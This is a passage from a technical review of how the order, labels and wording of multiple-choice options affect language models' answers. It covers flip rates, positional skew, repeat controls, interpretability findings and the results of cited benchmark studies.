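| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 80 stable questions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
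| Answers from 20 flipping questions | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| All answers | 112 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Share of all answers | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The skew is √[(0.15² + 3 × 0.05²) / 4] = 0.087. The pooled spread is √[(0.03² + 3 × 0.01²) / 4] = 0.017, which is 0.20 times the skew.

Now suppose another model flips on five of the 100 questions, and 17 of its 20 answers to those questions are A, with one on each other letter. Its totals across all 100 questions are also 112, 96, 96 and 96. The pooled spread is again 0.017, this time from a flip rate of 0.05 and a skew of 0.346. Someone who saw only the letter counts could not tell whether the flip rate was 0.2 or 0.05.

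Park and Lee tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and compared base models with versions their developers had trained further, for example to follow instructions. In about one in six of the comparisons where the pooled spread and the flip rate both showed statistically clear changes, the two moved in opposite directions. Park and Lee recommend reporting the flip rate and the skew separately, alongside accuracy.

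The identity is arithmetic, so it doesn't explain why a model flips or which letters it favours. It also requires a balanced set of orderings. If an evaluator draws four orders at random, a stable question may have its chosen option at A twice and at D never, which makes the letter counts uneven without any flip. With random sets, the pooled spread typically differed from the product by about a sixth. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the unevenness from stable questions, which again requires no answer key.

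### Accuracy by the letter of the correct option

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed RStd, a measure that uses the answer key. For each letter, the evaluator calculates the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct option has that letter. RStd is the standard deviation of those accuracies. A model that favours A will do better when the correct option is A than when it is another letter, which raises its RStd.

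If the evaluator asks each question only in its published order, each letter is the correct answer to a different set of questions, and some sets may be harder than others. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) contains a clear example, a test in which GPT-4.1 mini saw one option at a time and rated how likely it was to be right. With no list or letters, the model could not favour a position. Its RStd on MMLU was still 3.2 percentage points, higher than the 2.0 for the same model with ordinary lettered questions over all rotations.

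Much of the model's lower accuracy when the correct answer was D came from options such as "all of the above", which are hard to judge without seeing the rest. They were the correct option in 41 questions, and in 37 of these they were option D. When Hanna and Feng left those questions out, the model's accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%, close to the 83.5–86.6% at the other letters.

Rotating the options solves this problem, because each question then appears once with its correct option at each letter. Questions that the model always gets right then add the same amount to its accuracy at every letter, and questions on which it always picks the same wrong option add nothing. Only the flipping questions can make accuracy differ between letters, so RStd equals the flip rate times the standard deviation of the flipping questions' accuracy across the letters. RStd can therefore be low even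 when the flip rate is high, as long as the model does about equally well on the flipping questions wherever the correct option is placed.

### Telling an order effect from a changed mind

Models behind commercial interfaces can give different answers to the same prompt. Hanna and Feng point out that this may happen even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random variation. Some answers that change after reordering would therefore have changed anyway. The repeat control measures this by asking the question again in the same order and counting how often the chosen option changes.

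Measuring the effect of option order requires the same number of calls with reordered options as with the original order repeated. Suppose a model gives a stray answer 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to order. Two calls would then disagree on roughly 10% of questions, while four calls would disagree at least once on about 19%. An evaluator who compared four different orderings with only two calls in the original order would therefore see an order effect even if there were none.

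McNemar's test is the usual way to compare scores between two conditions. It uses only the questions whose correctness changed. If the order made no difference to accuracy, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would be equally likely. The test calculates how likely an imbalance at least as large as the observed one would be in that case.

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the options in 1,700 difficult questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 170 of them, or 10%. It went from right to wrong on 56, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52, so its score rose by six questions. McNemar's test, which uses only the first two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.65, so there is no sign that the reversal affected accuracy.

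A non-significant result doesn't prove that two scores are equal, since there may be too few questions to detect a difference. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, therefore added an equivalence test to a study of the American law school admission exam, to check whether the data could rule out a difference larger than two percentage points, the chosen margin. Ku could use this test on 1,037 questions from ten past exams, but the latest exam's 77 questions were too few.

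### The early experiments

In the best-known demonstration of order sensitivity, Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer in the MMLU questions to A, then to B, and so on. A model that chose answers by content would have scored about the same each time. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five of the models they tested.

| Model | Published order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
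|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B's accuracy rose 15 points when every correct answer was at A and fell 12 points when every correct answer was at D. On random samples of 1,000 questions with equal numbers of correct answers at each letter, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Falcon-inst-40B instead did best with the correct answers at D, and gpt-3.5-turbo did best with them at C.

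These effects are large, but the experiment is designed to produce them. When all the correct answers are at A, a preference for A helps on every question. In an ordinary shuffled test, it helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the total score moves much less. Zheng and colleagues also read the open models' answers from letter probabilities and gpt-3.5-turbo's from the first generated token. Written answers have since proved more stable than first-token answers in several models.

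Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka reported even larger numbers at about the same time. In *Order Matters*, a Megagon Labs summary of their work, they describe gaps of up to 75% between the lowest and highest accuracy that reordering could produce. GPT-4 had a gap of 13.1% on a benchmark where its accuracy exceeded 90%.

These extremes come from "oracle reordering", which means choosing each question's order with knowledge of the right answer. The best case counts a question as right if any order leads the model to the correct answer, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any order leads the model to a wrong one. The gap is roughly the share of questions whose correctness depends on the order. A single shuffled test would not show a swing of 75 points, because the worst order differs from question to question. The gap also leaves out switches between two wrong options, so it is not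 the rate at which answers change.

Two of their other findings have held up well. The gap correlated strongly with the error rate, so models were most sensitive to option order on the benchmarks where they scored lowest. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably shrink the gap.

### Flip rates in 2026

Hanna and Feng measured flip rates for four fairly small models on 1,140 MMLU questions and on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The models had to reply with only a letter. The table gives accuracy for the published option order, and the flip rate and RStd across all rotations.

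| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.3 |

Llama changed its answer on more than half of the MMLU questions, and even the two commercial models changed theirs on about a fifth. The 95% confidence intervals for MMLU extend only two or three percentage points either side, so chance in which questions were chosen can't explain rates this high. All four models changed their answers much less often on ARC, where they were also more accurate.

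Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why a single measure isn't enough. More than one in five of its answers on MMLU changed when the options were reordered, slightly more than for GPT-4.1 mini, but its RStd was about a fifth of GPT-4.1 mini's. An evaluator who looked only at RStd would have wrongly concluded that order barely affected its answers.

Hanna and Feng caution that variation at the companies hosting the models may have caused some of these flips. They repeated some conditions on 100 questions per benchmark, but not the full set of rotations. The 20% for GPT-4.1 mini is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often the order itself changed its answer across the four rotations.

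In the larger set of open models that Ok, Park and Lee tested, more accurate models also flipped less often. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95 across all combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that rarely answers wrongly can't change its answer often. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was 75% or less, a range in which this limit had no effect.

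When questions are easy, reordering the options can leave almost all answers unchanged. Khan and L tested gemma4-31b, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on every rotation of the options in three small sets of classification questions.

| Task | Options | Questions | Mean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3 | 106 | 99.4% | 0.9% |
| Type of hardware failure | 5 | 82 | 96.6% | 2.4% |
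| Support tickets in a data format | 3 | 58 | 96.6% | 0.0% |

The percentages represent one flip, two flips and no flips. A true flip rate of up to about 5% could still produce no flips in 58 questions. The question sets are also easier than most real ones, because another language model wrote the questions and Khan and L discarded any that it labelled differently on a second look. This removed many of the ambiguous questions on which flips are most likely. Still, the multiple-choice format alone doesn't make a capable model's answers unstable. When classification and extraction questions have clear evidence, the model can give nearly the same answers in every order.

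### Frontier models and the repeat control

Park and Lee also tested three closed OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. Each model answered every question with a single letter in each of the four cyclic orderings, then answered the first ordering again. The last two columns both compare pairs of calls, so they are a fair test of what reordering adds.

| Model | Flip rate over four orderings | Positional skew | Changed when asked again in the same order | Changed between two orders |
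|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 0.019 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 0.026 | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 34.2% | 0.011 | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For sol and GPT-5.6-terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking again in the same order. Only GPT-6-luna changed its answer more often when the order changed, by about four percentage points, a statistically clear difference. Most of luna's changes would have appeared without any reordering. Without the repeat control, luna would look highly sensitive to order, with terra some way behind.

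The positional skews were also small, and a conservative test found no clear preference for particular letters in any of the three models. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the flip rates is due to order and how much to noise, because its measurements can't separate the two. It also doesn't compare these models with the open ones, whose answers it treats as repeatable.

These results don't show that frontier models have become insensitive to option order. MMLU is now easy for the best models, so few of their answers can change. In Ku's law exam study, GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the larger set of questions. If its accuracy after shuffling was similar, at most about 2.4% of its answers changed between the two orders, since each change requires a wrong answer in at least one order. Ku found that shuffling had no meaningful effect on the performance of the eight models tested. A steady score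 nearly guarantees stable answers for the strong models, but the weakest scored 56.7% and could have changed many answers while its score stayed about the same.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which Tamba tested four commercial models with every order of the options. Tamba could detect position bias only where the models' usual accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

The results are different for harder questions. Song and colleagues used 1,700 questions from graduate-level subjects and law exams, some with as many as 32 options. Six recent general-purpose models, running with little reasoning, scored between about 56% and 72%. Each model's accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 points across eight option orders. However, when the researchers reversed the options, the number of changed answers differed widely between models, as the three below show.

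| Model | Right to wrong, wrong to right or wrong to wrong | Share of questions | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 170 | 10.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 459 | 27.0% | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 620 | 36.5% | 26 |

GPT-6.1-sol was tested in both studies. Its answers differed between two orders on 1.6% of the MMLU questions and 10.0% of the harder set. The gap is probably due mainly to the questions, though the studies also used different prompts and numbers of options. Song and colleagues also kept each option's label attached when they moved it, so only the positions changed, whereas in the cyclic orderings of Ok, Park and Lee, an option gets a new letter whenever it moves.

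The counts in the table include any answers that would have changed even if the question had been repeated exactly, without reordering the options. Such changes can matter because all six general-purpose models repeated their choices less consistently than the two versions of Jev, the commercial model at the centre of the study. Jev returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing a reply, and other developers have built models that imitate it.

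The imitations provide a cleaner test because their answers are so repeatable. When the same request was sent eight times, twelve of them chose the same option every time on 91.9% to 100% of questions. When the eight requests used different orders, the same models got at least one answer wrong on 23.2% to 64.2% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Noise can't account for losses that large, so a model can be almost perfectly consistent on identical requests and still depend heavily on the order of the options.

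Jev's answers also changed when the options were reordered. Version 1.14 got 840 questions wrong in the original order and 1,079 wrong in at least one of the eight orders, although its accuracy stayed within a range of 1.5 points across them. It was still getting new questions wrong in the last order, so testing eight did not find every order-dependent answer.

Reordering seems to change answers more often when there are more options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which tests language models adapted to work like Jev, finds that the flip rate grows with the number of options as the predictions become less certain. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found no clear link between the number of options and sensitivity to order, but they compared different benchmarks, which also varied in difficulty. The newer result suggests that option order may be a particular problem in extraction tasks that offer a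 model 19 relation types or 47 admission tags at once.

Whether a bias shows up can also depend on the task. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a strong position bias in GPT-6 Luna, which had shown no clear letter preference on the MMLU test. On questions that included an image, the model's accuracy in the original order was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points above its average over shuffled orders. The bias may have interacted with the fixed order, or the model may have seen that order in training, but in either case a benchmark's published order is not a neutral baseline.

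Any claim about whether current models are sensitive to option order needs to specify the model, the questions and how the answers were extracted. The large effects found in 2023 don't appear in frontier models on easy questions. Without repeated runs in the same order, ordinary variation can be mistaken for an order effect. Order effects are still worth testing for on hard questions with long lists of options.

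### Changes in model rankings

Option order can also change which model scores higher. With MMLU's options in their published order, gpt-3.5-turbo beat llama-30B by 14 points. With every correct answer at A, llama-30B led by 68.2% to 65.3%. That arrangement is extreme, but milder ones can also change the ranking when models' scores are close. Park and Lee cite 2024 work by Alzahrani and colleagues in which reordering changed benchmark rankings.

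Ok, Park and Lee compared pairs of open models on each benchmark with at least three options. In 15.4% of the pairs, the model that led in one cyclic ordering of the options trailed in another. They also calculated that a model's accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when all the correct answers were at its best letter than when they were at its worst. This gap is smaller than llama-30B's 27 points in 2023, but more than enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard if correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters.

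Flip rates help show whether reordering the options could reverse one model's lead over another. Between two cyclic orderings, each model's accuracy can change by no more than its flip rate, so the gap between two models can change by no more than the sum of their flip rates. A lead larger than that sum cannot reverse. If one model flips on 4% of questions and the other on 6%, an 11-point lead will hold across those orderings. A three-point lead could reverse, but it might also hold in every order, because the sum is only a worst case.

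In practice, reordering the options often changes scores far less than this limit allows. Song and colleagues tested six general-purpose models whose scores spanned about 16 points, and reordering changed each model's score by less than three points. Changes of that size could have swapped models next to each other in the ranking, but not the highest and lowest.

### Questionnaires with no correct option

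Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to ask models about beliefs, values or policy, where no option is correct. Accuracy and RStd don't apply to these questions, but the flip rate and positional skew do, because neither needs an answer key. Order can matter more here than in a test, since it may change the view that the researcher reports. A model that always took the first option would "agree strongly" with every statement on one form and "disagree strongly" on the same form reversed. Measured effects can be much smaller, as in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which randomised the order of five possible responses to international crises. In its escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, where an even split would be 20%. With so many answers, this small difference is statistically clear, but the random order keeps it from favouring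 any one policy. Opinion scales are harder to shuffle because their answers have a natural sequence, so *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, reversed the scale instead. Its overall measure barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.584, although the more detailed results did show an effect of position. An overall measure can stay stable while answers to individual questions shift in opposite directions, so a researcher who wants to report a model's view on one question should ask it with the scale in both directions.

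## Why do models favour certain letters or positions?

If a model answers D too often, it may favour either the letter D or whichever option comes last. In an ordinary four-option question D is always last, so the answers fit both explanations. *PageRecall* (2026) describes this problem in a system that answers questions about scientific papers. On 50 test questions, the system answered A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22. Its developers could not tell from a single ordering whether the letter or the final position was responsible.

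Selection bias includes label bias, which is due to an option's letter, and position bias, which is due to its place in the list. Rotating the options changes each option's letter and place together, so an evaluator has to put the letters out of alphabetical order or leave them out to separate the two biases.

### Separating the letter from its place

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate the effect of letters from that of positions. First they shuffled the labels so that any letter could appear in any position, as in B, D, A, C. If position had caused the bias, accuracy should have evened out across the letters, and RStd should have fallen. Then they removed the labels and asked for the option itself, which left position as the only possible source of bias. The table shows the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, with RStd in percentage points and accuracy in percent.

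| Labels | MMLU RStd | MMLU accuracy | ARC RStd | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling the labels barely changed RStd, while removing them reduced it to almost zero. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause of selection bias and that position mattered less. Using other symbols as labels didn't solve the problem. On MMLU, RStd was 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4 and 6.8 with lower-case letters.

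Removing the labels also changed how the researchers measured the models' answers, which weakens the evidence from that experiment. With labels, they compared the probabilities the open models gave to each letter. Without labels, they compared the length-normalised probability of each option's text, so a fall in RStd could come from the new measurement as well as from the missing letters. Without labels, gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out a whole option instead of a letter. The shuffling experiment kept the measurement the same, but it put the letters in an unusual order, such as B, D, A, C, and accuracy dropped by more than three points.

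Some models, including llama-30B and falcon-40B, still clearly favoured certain positions when the option labels were removed. In llama-2-13B and llama-2-70B, removing the labels slightly raised RStd, a measure of selection bias, on MMLU and ARC. This could happen if the models' letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out when the labels were present.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated the two effects without removing the labels. They asked each question twice and counted how often the chosen content changed, using three kinds of reversal:

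- Reversing only the labels turns "A. roof, B. pipe" into "B. roof, A. pipe".
- Reversing whole options, each with its label attached, gives "B. pipe, A. roof".
- Reversing only the contents gives "A. pipe, B. roof", which is what an ordinary reordering does.

These reversals are easiest to interpret on two-option questions. A model that always picks the letter A changes its answer when the labels are reversed but not when whole options move, and a model that always picks the first option does the opposite. The first two rows of the table show these theoretical patterns. The other rows show the percentage of answers that changed for three sizes of Llama 2 on WinoGrande, a test of which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

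| Respondent | Labels reversed | Whole options reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always picks the first option | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |

The smallest model followed the position and the two larger ones followed the letter. An ordinary reordering of the options would not have shown this difference. These are extreme cases, since none of the models scored above 50% on this test.

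The commercial models that Wei and colleagues tested (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5) were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when whole options moved and 24.2% when only the labels did. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whereas RStd can stay low while many answers change, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one for another version of GPT-3.5. Random variation between calls would inflate both counts, so it can't easily explain why one is larger. Both kinds of bias are therefore real, and their relative size depends on the model and the measure.

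### Connecting an option to its letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to find the right option and then produce the symbol next to it. Robinson and colleagues call this second ability symbol binding. In their example, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, and still chose A when French beans came first and pizza last.

To measure symbol binding, the ability to link each option's letter to its content, researchers asked models 100 science questions with the options in different orders. They calculated how often each model chose its most frequent answer to a question, whatever its letter. A model that always chooses A scores 25% on four-option questions, and GPT-2 scored close to that. OpenAI had made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and InstructGPT by training it further to follow instructions. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored about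 twice as high as GPT-3.

A model that is poor at binding, or linking each letter to its option, can know the right answer and still pick the wrong letter. On the full set of 500 questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with lettered options and 57.4% with the best form of cloze scoring, which doesn't use letters. Codex scored 83.0% with letters and 65.6% without them.

Questions that require no knowledge give a cleaner test of whether a model can match an answer to its letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four colours as options. Every model they tested could write the colour with 100% accuracy, but some could not reliably give its letter. They also tested one open model, Olmo 7B, at different points in its training. Its accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to almost 100% between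 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though it still did poorly on harder tests.

An evaluator can run the same kind of check before an extraction test. If a model can't pick the letter of a word that the prompt has just given as the answer, its multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how well it reads documents. Most current models should pass. If a model passes and its answers still change with the order of the options, the cause must be something other than a basic failure to bind letters to options.

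### Close calls between two options

Zheng and colleagues describe a model's choice as the product of two quantities:

probability of a letter ∝ preference for that letter × support for the option beside it

A mild preference for a letter can change a model's answer only when its support for two options is close. The preference here includes position bias, because the letters stay in alphabetical order. Suppose that in the museum question a model's support is 0.50 for the burst pipe and 0.40 for the roof repairs, and its preference for A is 1.5 times its preference for B. The pipe wins by 0.75 to 0.40 when it is at A, but the roof wins by 0.60 to 0.50 when the two are swapped. If the support had been 0.80 and 0.10, the pipe would have won in both orders.

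The results that Ok, Park and Lee report for open models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* fit this account. They tested how well the gap between the two most probable letters in the published order identified the questions that flipped. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The median AUC was 0.85. It was still 0.76 among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering, so the gap does more than identify questions the model tends to miss.

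Accuracy also had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the flip rate, as reported earlier, but some of that correlation is arithmetic, because accuracy limits how many questions can flip. To see how much this limit explains, Ok, Park and Lee expressed each flip rate as a share of its maximum and shuffled those shares among the results. On the four-option tests where the limit applied, the shuffled data typically had a correlation of −0.95, as strong as the −0.94 in the real data, so the correlation there is no evidence of anything beyond the limit. Where the limit had no effect, the shuffled data showed almost no correlation, so the limit cannot explain the strong correlation in the real data. The relationship also held when they measured accuracy and flip rate on different questions.

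A model's uncertainty helps predict which questions flip, and its letter preference helps predict which letter it switches to. The researchers Ok, Park and Lee estimated each model's preference from 5% of the questions and compared it with its answers to the flipping questions among the rest. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87 on four-option tests, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the similarity was −0.10.

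These are associations, and the paper makes no claim about what inside a model causes them. Its options were always lettered in alphabetical order, so the letter preference it found could be a position preference. The Italian reading-comprehension experiment by Labruna and colleagues comes closer to testing uncertainty as a cause. Removing the passage widened the gap between the two answer orders in most cases, but it also changed the task.

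### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's internal state to another's. Researchers can use activation patching to find out which parts of a model affect its answer. They run the model on two versions of a question, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

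In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They identified 45 components that accounted for most of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Some were "correct letter" heads, which use the label of the correct option to make that letter more probable. Others were "single letter" heads, which mostly attend to one fixed letter whatever the correct answer is. These are an obvious possible source of label bias, although several together might still help the model find the right answer.

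The correct letter heads combined information about label and position. Part of what they used resembled "the nth item in a list", and part was specific to A, B, C and D. When the researchers replaced these labels with random letters, a simplified version of the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the effect.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* shows the effect of familiar labels even more clearly. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo 7B Instruct gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the question. The model switched to the right symbols only at layer 29 of 32, whereas with the usual labels, layer 24 already determined the answer. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 its symbol.

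Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar sequence in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the winning option from the model's internal state. The probes could identify the winner right after the last option. When the researchers shuffled the labels without retraining the probes, the probes still identified the winner's place in the list at that point, but not its new letter, which became readable only just before the answer. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards.

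Position bias could enter at the first step and label bias at the second, which would explain why one model can have either or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure bias, so they did not test this. A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. When Wong and colleagues patched the winner signal right after the last option, the answer hardly changed, but patching it at the final token before the answer had a large effect.

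Another explanation is that in most transformer language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the internal state for option D can reflect options A to C, but the state for option A can't reflect the others. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) showed how much this restriction can lower accuracy when the passage comes last. Across 21 models and four reading tests, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage after them, almost as low as with no passage. Accuracy fell by 22.4 points when the correct option was A and by 9.9 points when it was D, the option closest to the passage.

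They also ruled out some other explanations. The models could still repeat the options accurately, so they had not forgotten them. Five worked examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with that order is unlikely to be the main cause. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points. When the researchers kept the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Models whose tokens can draw on text in both directions lost almost no accuracy when the order changed, though they also differ in size and training.

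This is strong evidence that an extraction test should put the passage first. It is weaker evidence about option order, because Ok and Lee moved only the passage. One-way reading makes the positions unequal, but it doesn't determine which position a model will favour.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove a position signal directly from reward models, which score answers and are used to train other models. It located directions in the models' internal states that encode whether the selected answer is at A, B, C or D, and erased them. On MMLU, this cut the spread of accuracy across positions from 15.0 to 7.7 points in one model and from 5.3 to 4.2 in another. The other three models had little spread to begin with and barely changed. The signal evidently contributed to the bias in the two models that improved, but it is unclear whether it encodes the letter or the place, because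 each letter always appears in the same place in these questions.

### Training data and examples in the prompt

The simplest explanation for a model's favourite letter is that it was the right answer more often in the training data, or that it is a common token in general. Some evidence supports this. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw an early preference for A in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and suggest that the token's frequency may be responsible. A, B, C and D also appear temporarily when the options are labelled Q, Z, R and X, which is hard to explain unless the model was trained on ordinary tests. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects, as one would expect if it had learned them in training.

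Letter frequency doesn't seem to fully explain these preferences. It should lead models trained on the same data to favour the same letters, but Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within the llama or llama-2 families. Wei and colleagues found large differences on ARC. Llama-2-7B chose A for 57.4% of questions and never chose D, while Llama-2-13B chose A for 1.4% and C for 43.4%. The correct answers were spread fairly evenly, with 22.6% at A.

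The training data may still be a cause, because the same data can have different effects in models of different sizes. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings interact. But nobody can predict from a model's family or from letter counts alone which letter it will favour.

A prompt can also create a preference. *ABCD* (2026) introduces NonsenseQA, a set of questions with meaningless content. A model should score about 25% on it, and any score well above that must come from the format or the examples in the prompt. With five worked examples and the usual letters, some models consistently scored above 50% because they had picked up a pattern in the examples' answers. The test can also replace the letters with dashes, which removes the labels but keeps the positions.

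The same thing happens with real questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved all the correct MMLU answers to A, then all to B, and so on, as in the 2023 experiment but with newer models. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst letter. In the first two columns of results, the model answered directly.

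| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The five examples greatly widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and narrowed it somewhat for the other four models. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. They also conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model was more biased than the rest, but Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when answering directly.

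Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 trained to reason at length had even less bias. Both mechanisms described above could contribute. Reasoning lets the model choose between close options before it has to produce a letter, and because the reasoning comes after the whole list, it can draw on every option. Ok and Lee found that reasoning also reduced the drop in performance when the passage came last, from 14.7 points to 7.5.

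The benefit did not carry over fully to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese on translated questions. Evaluators therefore have to measure which letters or positions a model favours with the prompt, examples and language of the real test.

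## Does the wording of the options change the answer?

An evaluator can keep the options in the same order and change their label style, length or wording. The model's answer should stay the same if the meaning does. Keeping the meaning the same is harder to guarantee than with reordering, because any rewrite may accidentally change the question.

### Label style

Changing the labels is the safest of these edits because it leaves the text of the options unchanged. In the 2023 tests of gpt-3.5-turbo described earlier, Zheng and colleagues tried three alternatives to the usual capital letters. The table shows accuracy in percent and RStd, which measures how much accuracy varies with the label of the correct option.

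| Labels | MMLU accuracy | ARC accuracy | MMLU RStd | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 67.2 | 84.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 66.5 | 82.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| a, b, c, d | 67.0 | 83.1 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 65.8 | 82.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Accuracy fell by at most two points, but RStd on MMLU ranged from 3.8 to 8.1. No simple rule explains the differences. Lower-case letters raised RStd on MMLU and lowered it on ARC, while adding brackets raised it on both. These results come from one old model, so they are weak evidence about which style suits a current one, but they show that an evaluator should use the same labels throughout a comparison.

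### Longer options

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, prompted GPT-4o to lengthen options without hinting at the answer. In their example, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", which doesn't indicate whether Paris is a capital. They then lengthened either only the correct option or only one distractor. The table gives accuracy on MMLU in percent.

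| Model | Original options | Correct option longer | One distractor longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 93.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

Lengthening an option made every model choose it more often, and the smallest model shifted most. Longer additions to the correct option had a larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% when that option had up to ten words and 84.0% when it had at least twenty.

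GPT-4o had access to the correct answers when it rewrote the options, so it could have added hints despite the instruction. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found one whose meaning had changed. Given the sample size, the true share of faulty rewrites could be as high as about 5%. That rate could explain GPT-4o's two-point loss in the last column, but not the 53-point difference between the two conditions for the smallest model.

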